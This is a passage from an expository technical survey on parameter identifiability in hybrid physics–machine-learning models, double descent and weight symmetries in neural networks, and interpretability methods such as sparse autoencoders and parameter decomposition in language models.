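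The same thing happened with real night-time measurements from Neustift. Double machine learning gave an average Q₁₀ of 1.41, which agrees with an earlier estimate of 1.41 ± 0.1 from other research. Ordinary training gave about 1.3 without temperature as a network input and 2.8 with it. For every 10 degrees of warming, respiration would rise by 30 per cent with the first of these two values and by 180 per cent with the second.

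The real-data analysis also included the dryness of the air in x. Warmer air can hold more water, and water availability affects respiration, so temperature also affects respiration indirectly, through dryness. Including dryness removes this indirect effect and leaves the immediate one, which is what Cohrs and colleagues wanted Q₁₀ to represent. The choice of x therefore helps to define the parameter, as the choice between including and omitting current weight did in the blood-pressure example. Choosing inputs only by how well the model predicts could unintentionally change what Q₁₀ means.

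Once Q₁₀ has been estimated, the flexible part of the model can use temperature too. Cohrs and colleagues divided the measured respiration by the temperature factor and trained a new network on the result, this time with temperature as an input. Q₁₀ was already fixed, so the new network could improve the predictions without changing it.

### Penalising the size of the flexible part

Often the physical equation and the missing process depend on the same inputs, so the modeller cannot separate them in this way. Many combinations of the two then fit the data equally well, and the modeller needs a criterion other than fit to choose between them.

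Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, prefer the combination with the smallest flexible part. They write the rate of change of a system as

dX/dt = F_p(X) + F_a(X)

where F_p is a physical equation with unknown parameters and F_a is a neural network. Of all the pairs that reproduce the data, their method looks for the one in which F_a has the smallest average square. Training minimises the size of F_a plus a multiple of the prediction error, and gradually raises the multiple so that the network can't stay small by fitting badly.

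They prove that if there is always exactly one physical model nearest to the true dynamics, this choice is unique and the method selects that model. But the nearest model need not have the true parameters. In O'Hagan's machine, minimizing the correction δ between 0 and 4 makes β identifiable, but gives its pseudo-true value of 0.566, the same value as fitting the straight line alone.

The results can still be good if the missing process has little in common with the known one. In one of their simulations, the physical equation describes a pendulum without friction and the network must supply the friction. Friction depends on the pendulum's speed, which is greatest at the bottom of the swing, where the restoring force is zero. Friction and the restoring force are therefore almost uncorrelated over a full swing, so the physical equation can't account for much of the friction. For small swings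 that start from rest and die away completely, the nearest frictionless model has a period only about 2 per cent too long at the friction they used.

Yin and colleagues report an average error of 4.0 per cent in the pendulum's parameter, compared with 13.2 per cent for the frictionless equation alone. In a simulated wave, the error fell from 10.4 to 0.3 per cent. In a simulated chemical system, where two substances spread and react but the physical equation describes only the spreading, it fell from 67.6 to 2.3 per cent. Adding a network to the chemical model without the penalty reduced the error to 6.4 per cent, so most of the improvement there came from the extra flexibility. As with the quadratic term in the machine, a larger model class made the estimates of the physical parameters more accurate.

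A large contribution from the trained network also suggests that the physical equation leaves something out, although it doesn't identify what. For the pendulum, the squared size of the contribution was 8.5 when the equation was complete and 132 when it omitted friction.

### Penalising departures from the physical model

The size of the network's output is a sensible measure only if that output is added to the physical model's output. In other hybrids, the network transforms the physical output, for example by turning the angle of a pendulum into an image, and a small network output would mean a dark image. Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, compare the hybrid with a reduced version that replaces the network with something very simple, such as a linear function. Training penalises the difference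 between the two versions' predictions. If the network's output is added and the noise is normally distributed, the main part of this penalty is the squared size that Yin and colleagues use.

In their model, a separate network estimates the physical parameters of each system from its data. They train this network partly on examples simulated with the physical equation alone, for which the correct parameters are known. This makes the network less likely to use these parameters to encode other information.

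They tested the method on pendulums with friction and an external force, using a physical equation that included neither. The table gives the average errors on new pendulums.

| Model | Error in the predicted angle | Error in the frequency ω |
|---|---|---|
| Physical equation only | 1.55 | 0.232 |
| Hybrid without penalties | 0.370 | 1.04 |
| Hybrid with penalties | 0.363 | 0.229 |

Without the penalties, the hybrid fitted the motion well but estimated the frequency badly. With them, it still fitted well, and its frequency estimate was about as accurate as that of the physical equation alone. The penalties prevented the network from making the estimate worse but did not correct the physical equation's own error, as one would expect from a method that keeps the hybrid close to its physical part.

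### Searching for flat minima

Both penalties require the modeller to decide what the hybrid should look like without its network, which is hard when several networks and equations feed into one another. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) proposes a preference that doesn't depend on how the parts are connected.

Takeishi looks for a flat minimum of the loss, the number that measures the misfit and that training minimises. At a flat minimum, the network's weights can change somewhat without much harm to the fit. The idea is that the network has a simpler task when the physical parameters are right. If they are wrong, the network has to cancel their effect precisely, and the solution sits at the bottom of a narrow valley in the loss, where small changes to the weights ruin the fit.

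The method minimises the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

minimise over θ and φ: the largest L(θ, φ + ε) with |ε| ≤ ρ

where L is the loss, θ stands for the physical parameters and φ for the network's weights. At each training step, the computer moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and works out there how the loss could be reduced. It then returns to the original weights and applies that improvement. The physical parameters stay put during the trial move. A loss that was flat in their direction would be a bad sign, since it would mean that very different physical values fitted equally well.

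Takeishi compared this with training without a penalty and with the two penalties described above. The table shows averages over five runs. The penalty applies to the size of the network in the first two tasks and to the departure from the physical model in the last two.

| Task | Parameter error: no penalty | Penalty | Flat minima | Prediction error: no penalty | Penalty | Flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
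| Pendulum, from angles | 0.0199 | 0.00037 | 0.0040 | 0.091 | 0.431 | 0.082 |
| Chemical reaction and diffusion | 0.00093 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Pendulum, from images | 0.122 | 0.117 | 0.058 | 9.07 | 8.98 | 9.75 |
| Wind tunnel | 0.696 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 51.1 |

In the first row, the size penalty made the pendulum's frequency more than 50 times as accurate but the prediction error almost five times as large, so the most accurate parameter and the best predictions came from different models. Searching for flat minima improved both, though less for the parameter. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights did slightly better than that search on this task, with errors of 0.0026 and 0.080.

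The wind tunnel is a real apparatus in which two fans and a hatch affect the air pressure. The physical parameter is a ratio between 0 and 1 that describes the airflow from the fans, and its reference value is 0.7. Without a penalty, the parameter error was 0.696, so the estimate was almost zero, yet the predictions were nearly as good as those of the other methods. The ordinary weight penalty didn't help. The search for flat minima reduced the parameter error to 0.022 and slightly improved the predictions.

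A simulated spring shows how the size penalty can fail. The true acceleration is −αv + βv³, where v is the displacement, but the physical equation contains only −αv. The two terms rise and fall together, so the penalty favours a value of α that absorbs some of the cubic term. In a nearly sinusoidal oscillation of amplitude A with β = 1, the nearest linear equation makes α too low by about 3A²/4, or 0.19 at an amplitude of 0.5. With a true α of 1, Takeishi found an average error of 0.187 with the size penalty and 0.013 with flat minima.

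These figures are more favourable than a scientist could expect in practice, because for every method Takeishi selected the model with the smallest parameter error, which requires knowing the true parameters. Scientists usually select the model that predicts best on data held back from training, but in these hybrids good predictions were not a reliable sign of good parameters. Takeishi's selection may also explain some of the pendulum's poor predictions under the size penalty, because it did not discourage a very strong penalty. If the predictions matter, Takeishi suggests fixing the physical parameters and retraining the network, much as Cohrs and colleagues did after estimating Q₁₀.

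Takeishi cautions that neither this method nor the existing ones will necessarily find the correct value without specific assumptions about how the data arose, and that often no correct value exists. The second claim is true of some parameters, but not of a pendulum's frequency or the loss-free rate of O'Hagan's machine. Someone could measure these in another experiment and check whether the preference for a simple network had led to the correct value.

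Knowing where the physical equation is accurate gives a firmer basis for choosing the constraint on the correction. Li and Xiong fix the average of the correction in advance, and they suggest setting it to zero only over inputs where the equation is known to be most accurate. In the machine, requiring a zero average only for efforts between 0 and 0.5 gives β = 0.639, much closer to the true 0.65 than the 0.575 obtained over the full range. However, the estimate is noisier because it depends on measurements at low effort.

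### Learning from several related systems

A wrong division between physics and network can fit one recording perfectly but fail on another from the same system. Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* to train a hybrid on many related systems, such as pendulums with different frequencies, friction and external forces. For each system, a network computes settings for the flexible part from a few example recordings, and the hybrid must then fit other recordings of the same system. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model learns from many tasks how to adapt to a new one.

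They prove that the settings of the flexible part are identifiable, up to a linear transformation, if the training data contain enough different systems. A flexible part with three unknown quantities, each described by a mean and a variance, requires at least 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 systems. In an experiment with pendulums, the correlation between the learned settings and the true quantities passed 0.85 with seven systems and levelled off from eight.

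The theorem doesn't cover the physical parameters, and the improvement varied for these. The table gives mean squared errors for the method and for two hybrids, one trained with the penalty of Yin and colleagues and the other with that of Takeishi and Kalousis.

| Simulated system | Size penalty | Departure penalty | Several related systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with friction and external force | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
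| Heat carried by a moving fluid | 0.019 | 0.00071 | 0.00013 |
| Double pendulum | 0.458 | 0.397 | 0.385 |

The hybrids differed much more in how well they predicted a new recording. On the forced pendulum, their errors on the recording used to infer the parameters were 0.052, 0.027 and 0.029, in the order of the table. When the same pendulum started from another position, the errors were 2.37, 1.74 and 0.069. Ye and colleagues propose this second error as a check on real data, where the true parameters are unknown. The check has limits, because on the double pendulum even the best hybrid hardly improved the physical parameters.

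The method also requires knowing which recordings come from the same system. For videos of a real double pendulum, the researchers assumed that each clip came from the same system as the seven before it. This kept the method's prediction error close to its error in reproducing a clip, while the errors of the other two hybrids grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Spitieris and Steinsland (2022), in *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes*, share data between individuals within the Bayesian framework of Kennedy and O'Hagan. In their main application, blood pressure, the physical parameters describe the resistance and elasticity of a patient's arteries. Each patient has a separate discrepancy term, but the typical size and smoothness of these terms can be common to all patients. Data from the whole group then help determine that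 size and smoothness, which a modeller with only one patient would have to assume.

They tested the approach on simulated patients and on a simple curve with ten simulated individuals. Without a discrepancy term, the parameter estimates were wrong and overconfident. Giving each individual a separate discrepancy term produced ranges that included the true values but could be too wide to be useful. Sharing information between individuals narrowed the ranges without making them overconfident. This improvement depends on the individuals being similar in the way the model assumes. A flaw that shifted every patient's estimate in the same direction would be harder to detect by comparing patients.

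### Selecting a few terms from a large library

Another approach uses flexibility only while searching for a model. In 2016, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). The modeller chooses a library of terms that might appear in the equation for a system's rate of change, such as v, v², v³ and sin v. The computer fits coefficients for all the terms at once, deletes terms whose coefficients are below a threshold, refits the rest, and repeats until no more terms are deleted. A library of 20 terms allows more than a million equations, but the selected equation may contain only two or three terms, each of which a scientist can compare with known physics.

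The fitting and deleting can go wrong even without noise, as they do with O'Hagan's machine. With a library of x and x² and efforts between 0 and 4, the first fit gives coefficients of 0.642 and −0.025. A threshold of 0.05 deletes the second term, and refitting moves β to 0.566. If the engineer measured effort in units ten times as large, the same coefficients would be 6.42 and −2.54, and both terms would stay, so the modeller has to scale the terms sensibly before comparing their coefficients. A library of powers also lacks the machine's real formula, x/(1 + 0.05x), so no threshold could recover it.

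Terms with nearly equal values over the measured range are hard to tell apart. For a pendulum that swings no further than 0.5 radians, sin v and v − v³/6 differ by at most 0.0003. If the method selected the second form, the coefficient of v would still give the squared frequency almost exactly, because both curves have the same slope at zero. But if it also deleted the cubic term, the estimated squared frequency would be about 3 per cent too low.

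The method also needs rates of change, but most instruments record only positions or amounts. Calculating the rates from differences between successive measurements magnifies measurement noise. Yin and colleagues report that this requires closely spaced data and is often unstable, so they fit whole trajectories instead.

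## More parameters than data points

SINDy removes most of its terms before anyone interprets the coefficients. A neural network usually keeps all its weights, and it can have far more weights than training examples. A model with that many parameters can generally fit every measurement exactly, including the noise. A standard statistics textbook warned that such a model "will typically generalize poorly", meaning it will predict badly on new inputs.

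### Double descent

In 2019, Belkin and colleagues showed that this warning does not always hold. They fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits with sums of randomly chosen waves, adjusting only the coefficient of each wave. As they added waves, the error on new images first fell and then rose, like the textbook curve. With 10,000 waves, just enough for an exact fit, the model could not classify digits at all. With more waves the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent and also found it in a small neural network. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces the discovery back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

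Linear regression is simple enough to show what happens. Suppose an outcome depends on p inputs, which are independent of one another and have mean 0 and variance 1. Let r² be the sum of the squared true coefficients, which measures the strength of the signal, and let σ² be the variance of the noise. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derive the error of predictions at new inputs when p and the number of measurements n are both large:

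p < n: squared bias = 0, variance = σ²p / (n − p)

p > n: squared bias = r²(1 − n/p), variance = σ²n / (p − n)

When p is larger than n, many exact fits exist, and the formulas apply to the one with the smallest coefficients. The table gives the results for 100 measurements with r² = 5 and σ² = 1, excluding the noise in the new measurement.

| Inputs | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
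| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 110 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 |

The variance of the prediction is the same with 1,000 inputs as with 10, so the textbook rule that a larger class means higher variance does not always hold. The bias grows with every input beyond the hundredth, even though all these classes contain the true relationship, because the fitted relationship no longer matches the true one on average.

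A single measurement y shows where the peak comes from. With one input x, an exact fit needs the coefficient y/x, which is very large if x is close to zero. With 100 inputs, the smallest exact fit has coefficients whose squares sum to y²/(x₁² + … + x₁₀₀²), and all 100 inputs are very unlikely to be close to zero at once. The extra inputs therefore let the model reproduce the noise with much smaller coefficients, which distort its predictions for other data less.

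The smallest models in the table predict best because they leave out no relevant inputs. If small models do lack relevant inputs, adding those inputs can reduce the bias as well as the variance, and Hastie and colleagues show that the lowest error can then lie beyond the point of exact fit. The second descent also depends on testing the model at new inputs. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar point out in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that extra parameters can't improve an exact fit at the inputs already measured, because the fit always reproduces the noise there.

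Curth and colleagues also question what the number of parameters measures. In one of Belkin's experiments, the researchers grew a decision tree until it fitted the data exactly, then added parameters by averaging more and more trees. Curth and colleagues moved the peak in error by starting to average earlier. For linear regression, they show that the smallest exact fit is equivalent to an ordinary fit with only n combinations of the inputs, however large p becomes. When they plotted error against an effective number of parameters instead, the curves for the methods they studied regained the textbook U shape. The model class keeps growing after this effective number stops increasing.

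The peak is also easy to avoid. Penalising large coefficients or stopping training early usually removes it, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) reports that it generally doesn't appear when researchers compare language models of increasing size. According to Wilson, many large language models have fewer parameters than training data points. Wilson calls the bias–variance "trade-off" a misnomer and gives the example of a polynomial with powers up to 15 and heavier penalties on the higher powers. On three test problems, it predicted as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same order, whatever the amount of data.

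Theorists can derive the peak exactly for linear regression and some related models, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says that there is still no complete theory. For neural networks, there is good experimental evidence that variance contributes to the peak. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) trained image classifiers of different widths after replacing 20 per cent of the labels with random ones. Individual networks showed the peak in test loss, but it disappeared when eight training runs were averaged, which reduces only the part of the error that differs between runs.

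### The smallest exact fit

A model can predict well even when its individual coefficients are inaccurate. When p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, so the value of each coefficient depends on which set the fitting procedure returns. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum.

A modeller can get the minimum-norm solution without choosing it. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly changes the coefficients a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In linear regression, each change is a weighted sum of the measured input vectors, so coefficients that start at zero never move in a direction that doesn't affect the fit. Hastie and colleagues prove that, from this starting point, the coefficients converge to the minimum-norm solution if the steps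 are small enough.

Suppose y = 2z and the model contains p identical copies of z. Any coefficients that add up to 2 give perfect predictions. One copy could have a coefficient of 2, or two copies could have coefficients of 1,000 and −998, with the rest zero in either case. The sum of squares is smallest when all the coefficients are equal, so the minimum-norm solution gives each copy 2/p. With 1,000 copies, each coefficient is 0.002, and it shrinks toward zero as copies are added. Someone who read these coefficients separately would conclude that no input matters much, although z determines y completely. Only the sum of the coefficients is meaningful, and it equals the effect of z on y.

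*Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* describes the same equal division under ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients. A penalty on the sum of their absolute values would be the same for every division of 2 into positive parts, so it would not determine which division results.

Even the equal division depends on the units. If one of the two copies of z is in units that make its values ten times as large, the minimum-norm coefficients are 0.0198 for z and 0.198 for 10z. The rescaled copy then contributes 99 per cent of the prediction, though both copies contain the same information.

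### Independent inputs

No amount of data could determine separate coefficients for inputs that are identical copies of each other. When the inputs are independent, each coefficient has a definite true value that enough measurements would reveal. But with fewer measurements than inputs, the minimum-norm solution makes the coefficients too small.

Each measurement provides information about one direction in the space of coefficients. With n measurements and p coefficients, the solution keeps the part of the true coefficients that lies in those n directions and sets the rest to zero. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, all directions are equally likely, so the average estimate is n/p times the true coefficient. For 100 measurements and 1,000 coefficients, that is a tenth. Measurement noise has mean zero, so it doesn't change this average.

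Suppose that only one input matters, its true coefficient is 1, and there is no noise. The estimate of that coefficient is typically between 0.09 and 0.11. The true values of the other 999 coefficients are zero, but their estimates are typically about 0.01 in size, either positive or negative. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, call this the signal "bleeding" into other inputs. The estimate for the input that matters has a bias of −0.9, but its variance across datasets is low, which could make it look accurate.

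Prediction is also poor. The average squared error is 0.90, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Of this error, 0.81 comes from the coefficient that is too small and 0.09 from the 999 that should be zero. Multiplying every estimate by ten would make the estimates correct on average, but it would also magnify the false coefficients and raise the squared prediction error to 9.

The error is small only when the signal is weak, because there is then little to predict. If r² is 0.1 and σ² is 1, the squared error is about 0.2, which is small compared with the noise in a new measurement. But always predicting zero would give an error of only 0.1. Hastie and colleagues show that, with independent inputs and p > n, the minimum-norm solution is always worse than predicting zero when r² is no larger than σ².

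### The structure that makes prediction work

Unlike the copies of z, which are identical in every measurement, past or future, independent inputs can match one another only in the measurements that the modeller happens to have. In a simplified version of an example by Muthukumar and colleagues, the true relationship is the constant 1, and the data are its values at ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 0.9. The model adds up 100 cosine waves that complete between 0 and 99 cycles over the interval from 0 to 1.

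The wave with zero cycles is the constant. The waves with 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 cycles also equal 1 at all ten points, because they complete whole cycles between neighbouring points. The minimum-norm solution gives the constant and each of these nine waves a coefficient of 0.1. Their sum fits the ten measurements perfectly, but halfway between two neighbouring points the waves cancel, and the prediction is 0 instead of 1.

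The constant keeps more of its true coefficient if the faster waves are smaller, because they then need larger coefficients to have the same effect. For example, if each of the ten waves has half the height of the one before, the constant keeps three-quarters of its true coefficient, and would still do so however many further waves were added. Spreading also helps because it dilutes the noise along with the signal. Good predictions require inputs that vary strongly in the few directions that matter for the outcome and weakly in many others, which can absorb the noise.

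Inputs often have this structure when they are noisy readings of the same underlying quantity. Suppose 1,000 sensors all record z, each with independent errors as large as the variation in z, and again y = 2z. After 100 measurements, the minimum-norm solution has a squared prediction error of about 0.005, compared with 4 for always predicting zero. With 1,000 independent inputs, the same total signal and the same number of measurements, the error would be 3.6. Predictions from the sensors are much better because the sensors' errors largely cancel in the sum, and Hastie and colleagues find that in models of this kind the prediction error keeps falling as more inputs are added.

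Yet each sensor has a coefficient of only about 0.002. With 500 sensors it would be about 0.004, so the coefficient depends more on how many other sensors are in the model than on the sensor itself. The coefficients sum to 1.98, close to the true effect of z. A reader who knows that the sensors measure the same thing can recover a physical quantity from the sum, but not from any single coefficient.

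### Why a single network weight has no fixed value

In a neural network, many different sets of weights produce exactly the same function, so even unlimited data could not distinguish them. A hidden unit, which lies between the input and the output, applies a fixed function to the sum of its weighted inputs and passes on the result through its outgoing weights. The next layer adds up the contributions of all the units, so reordering the units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, as Zhao illustrates in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, and two such layers have about 13 trillion.

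Many networks also allow a continuous change. A common choice for the fixed function, called ReLU, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. *Flat oceans* (2026) gives the identity for one such unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b:

b·σ(ax) = (b/c)·σ(cax) for any c > 0

where σ now stands for the ReLU function. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 does exactly the same as one with weights of 200 and 0.03. If the unit has several incoming weights or an added constant, all of them must change by the same factor. A large weight is therefore no evidence that a connection is important. The individual weights are structurally non-identifiable, like the two elimination rates in the drug example.

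A researcher could remove much of this freedom by convention, for instance by rescaling each unit so that the squares of its incoming weights add up to one, then sorting the units by outgoing weight. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that for some networks, reordering and rescaling are the only changes that leave the function the same, so the function determines the weights once the convention is in place. Other networks have further symmetries. If two units have identical incoming weights, for example, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function, as with two copies of z. The paper's experiments suggest that further symmetries become more likely with depth.

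Such a convention makes it easier to compare two networks, but it doesn't connect a weight to anything outside the network. It also assumes that the researcher knows the whole function. When there are more weights than training examples, networks that compute different functions can fit the same data exactly, and the training procedure determines which one the researcher gets.

Reordering and rescaling do not affect a physical parameter that is outside the network. In the respiration model of Cohrs and colleagues, for example, reordering the hidden units that calculate the base respiration would not change Q₁₀.

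## Large neural networks: what can be read instead of single weights

The function a neural network computes usually doesn't determine the value of a single weight, because reordering or rescaling the hidden units changes the weights but not the function. Other parts of the network could still have a stable meaning, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithm a trained network carries out, have proposed several candidates. Most of their work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It alternates between attention layers, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and ordinary layers of hidden units, or neurons.

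### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated inputs, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations (the neurons' outputs). In 2022, Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network that had to compress its inputs into a smaller number of neurons and then reconstruct them.

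Suppose two neurons represent three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds up the products, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the result is exactly right. If the first two features are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Both features appear at half their true strength, so the arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together.

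The first neuron takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features. Someone looking only at this neuron would see it respond to all three, even though each feature has its own direction.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) found the same kind of mixing in a network trained on children's stories. They trained a transformer in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active at once. Most of these neurons responded to a recognisable concept, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. They then trained a compressed layer without this limit to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the compressed layer combined about 150 neurons from the sparse layer.

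### Features and circuits

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that searches for the directions automatically. It rewrites the activations x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x̂ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Here W_enc calculates a score for every direction on the list, TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_dec adds up the corresponding directions. b_enc and b_dec are constants. The list usually has many more directions than there are neurons. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it from the texts on which it is most active.

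A transcoder has the same form but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it imitates the layer's calculation as well as describing the result. A circuit is a group of neurons or features that together produce a particular behaviour.

Researchers can seldom check whether such features are the ones the network uses, because the true ones are unknown. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem with a sparse network in which each layer adds up exactly eight known vectors. They gave a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder the correct list length and K, then compared each true vector with the closest direction each method found. The average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.47 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the transcoder, compared with about 0.24 for an equally long list of random directions. The autoencoder had therefore found some real structure,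 but most of its features were poor copies of the network's vectors.

Feature splitting is another objection. As the list gets longer, a broad feature tends to split into narrower ones, so a feature's meaning depends partly on the list length the researcher chose, much as the coefficient of a single sensor depended on how many other sensors were in the model. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) adds that the reconstructions contain substantial errors and that sparse features are not necessarily the most interpretable.

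An explanation can reproduce the network's behaviour and still describe the wrong steps. A cross-layer transcoder has features that contribute to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests one on a toy network of logical operations whose circuit was known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

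Some researchers have answered these objections by returning to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, so no separately trained list of features is needed. Others have returned to the weights, but look for combinations that work together.

### Splitting the weights into components

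A network does not need everything it has learned for every input. Braun and colleagues give the example of the fact that the sky is blue. The network may store it in weights scattered over several layers, but removing that stored fact should not affect its output on a text about something else. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights as one long vector θ* and looks for component vectors P₁, P₂, …, P_C of the same length. Training pursues three goals:

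1. **Faithfulness.** The components should add up to the original weights, so training minimises the average squared difference between θ* and P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.
2. **Minimality.** Few components should be enough for any one input. The method estimates how strongly each component affects the output, adds up only the most important ones, and runs the network with that sum as its weights. Training reduces the difference between this output and the original.
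3. **Simplicity.** Each component should do little. Training penalises an approximation to the rank of its weight matrices. A matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, responds to a single direction in its input and produces a single direction in its output.

Without the last goal, the whole network could count as one component. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy networks, including the one that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. But every component had as many numbers as the entire network, so the method needed too much computing power for a language model.

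Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build on a cheaper method from 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition. It divides each weight matrix W separately into pieces of rank one:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Piece c multiplies the input by v_c to get a single number, then adds that multiple of u_c to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Training multiplies every piece by a random factor m_c between g_c and 1, and requires the network's output to stay almost the same. An essential piece, with g_c = 1, therefore keeps its full strength, while lower values of g_c let a piece be weakened further, or removed entirely if g_c = 0. A penalty on g_c keeps the number of important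 pieces small.

Removing all the unimportant pieces at once is too easy a test to pass, though it would be simpler. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, although removing either one alone changes the output by 5. Varying the pieces independently exposes such pairs. It also discourages a decomposition that memorises the data with a separate piece for every training example, because those pieces would interfere with one another's examples whenever they were switched on.

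Random factors can still miss a harmful combination. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the factors that damage the output most and trains the pieces so that even these do little harm.

### Results in language models

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces available, and an average token needed 205 of them. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but".

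The pieces together reproduced the network almost perfectly. The loss, which measures how little probability the network gives to the correct next token, was 2.72 with every piece at full strength and 2.71 in the original. Keeping only the pieces that mattered for each token raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original network had reached that level after 8 to 12 per cent of its training, so a description that uses only those pieces loses much of what the network learned later.

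The method avoided feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces eightfold, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, by a slightly different count, while transcoders used nearly every feature they were given. Its resistance to harmful combinations was limited. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst way to weaken supposedly unimportant pieces, and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance would be too strict, since a long enough search can exploit random noise in unused parts of the network, but they do not know how much resistance is enough.

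They also edited the network by hand. One piece was active at the start of emoticons, and they changed its output direction so that the network would complete a colon with the letter o. This worked but had some side effects on other text. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer. They had chosen this example because few pieces seemed to be involved, so it is weak evidence of how often such edits would succeed.

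*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tests parameter decomposition on larger models, using one weight matrix from each. Its method, ASPD, learns activation features and weight pieces together, and each feature switches one piece on or off. The pieces must reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, whereas VPD evaluates pieces by the network's final output. To measure readability, the researchers showed a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one intruder, and asked it to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

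| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |

VPD did no better than chance on the two larger models, which have about 2 and 8 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the matrix and the final output, but adding a local target raised VPD's scores only to 43, 25 and 24 per cent. The three matrices also came from different parts of their networks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

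ASPD's pieces were also useful for editing the 8-billion-parameter model. Cao and colleagues removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the change was confined to that feature. The edits were 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. However, ASPD omits VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that unimportant ones can vary independently. Its pieces are easier to read, but it offers less protection against pieces that cancel each other.

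### Whether larger networks are harder to read

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people could understand the units of nine vision models. They found no effect of model size or dataset size, although the newest models seemed less interpretable than older ones. In the same year, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each neuron in a version of GPT-2 and found that most of the descriptions were poor at predicting the neuron's activity.

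In the stories experiment, Korznikov and colleagues measured the effects of width and sparsity separately. They asked a language model to describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then to predict from that description alone whether the neuron would be active on other texts. Guessing would be right half the time. In ordinary networks, accuracy was 57 per cent with 256 neurons per layer, 61 per cent with 1,024 and 67 per cent with 8,192. When only eight of the 8,192 neurons were active at once, accuracy was 87 per cent. Neurons in wider layers were no harder to interpret, but the widest layers had 32 times as many of them as the narrowest.

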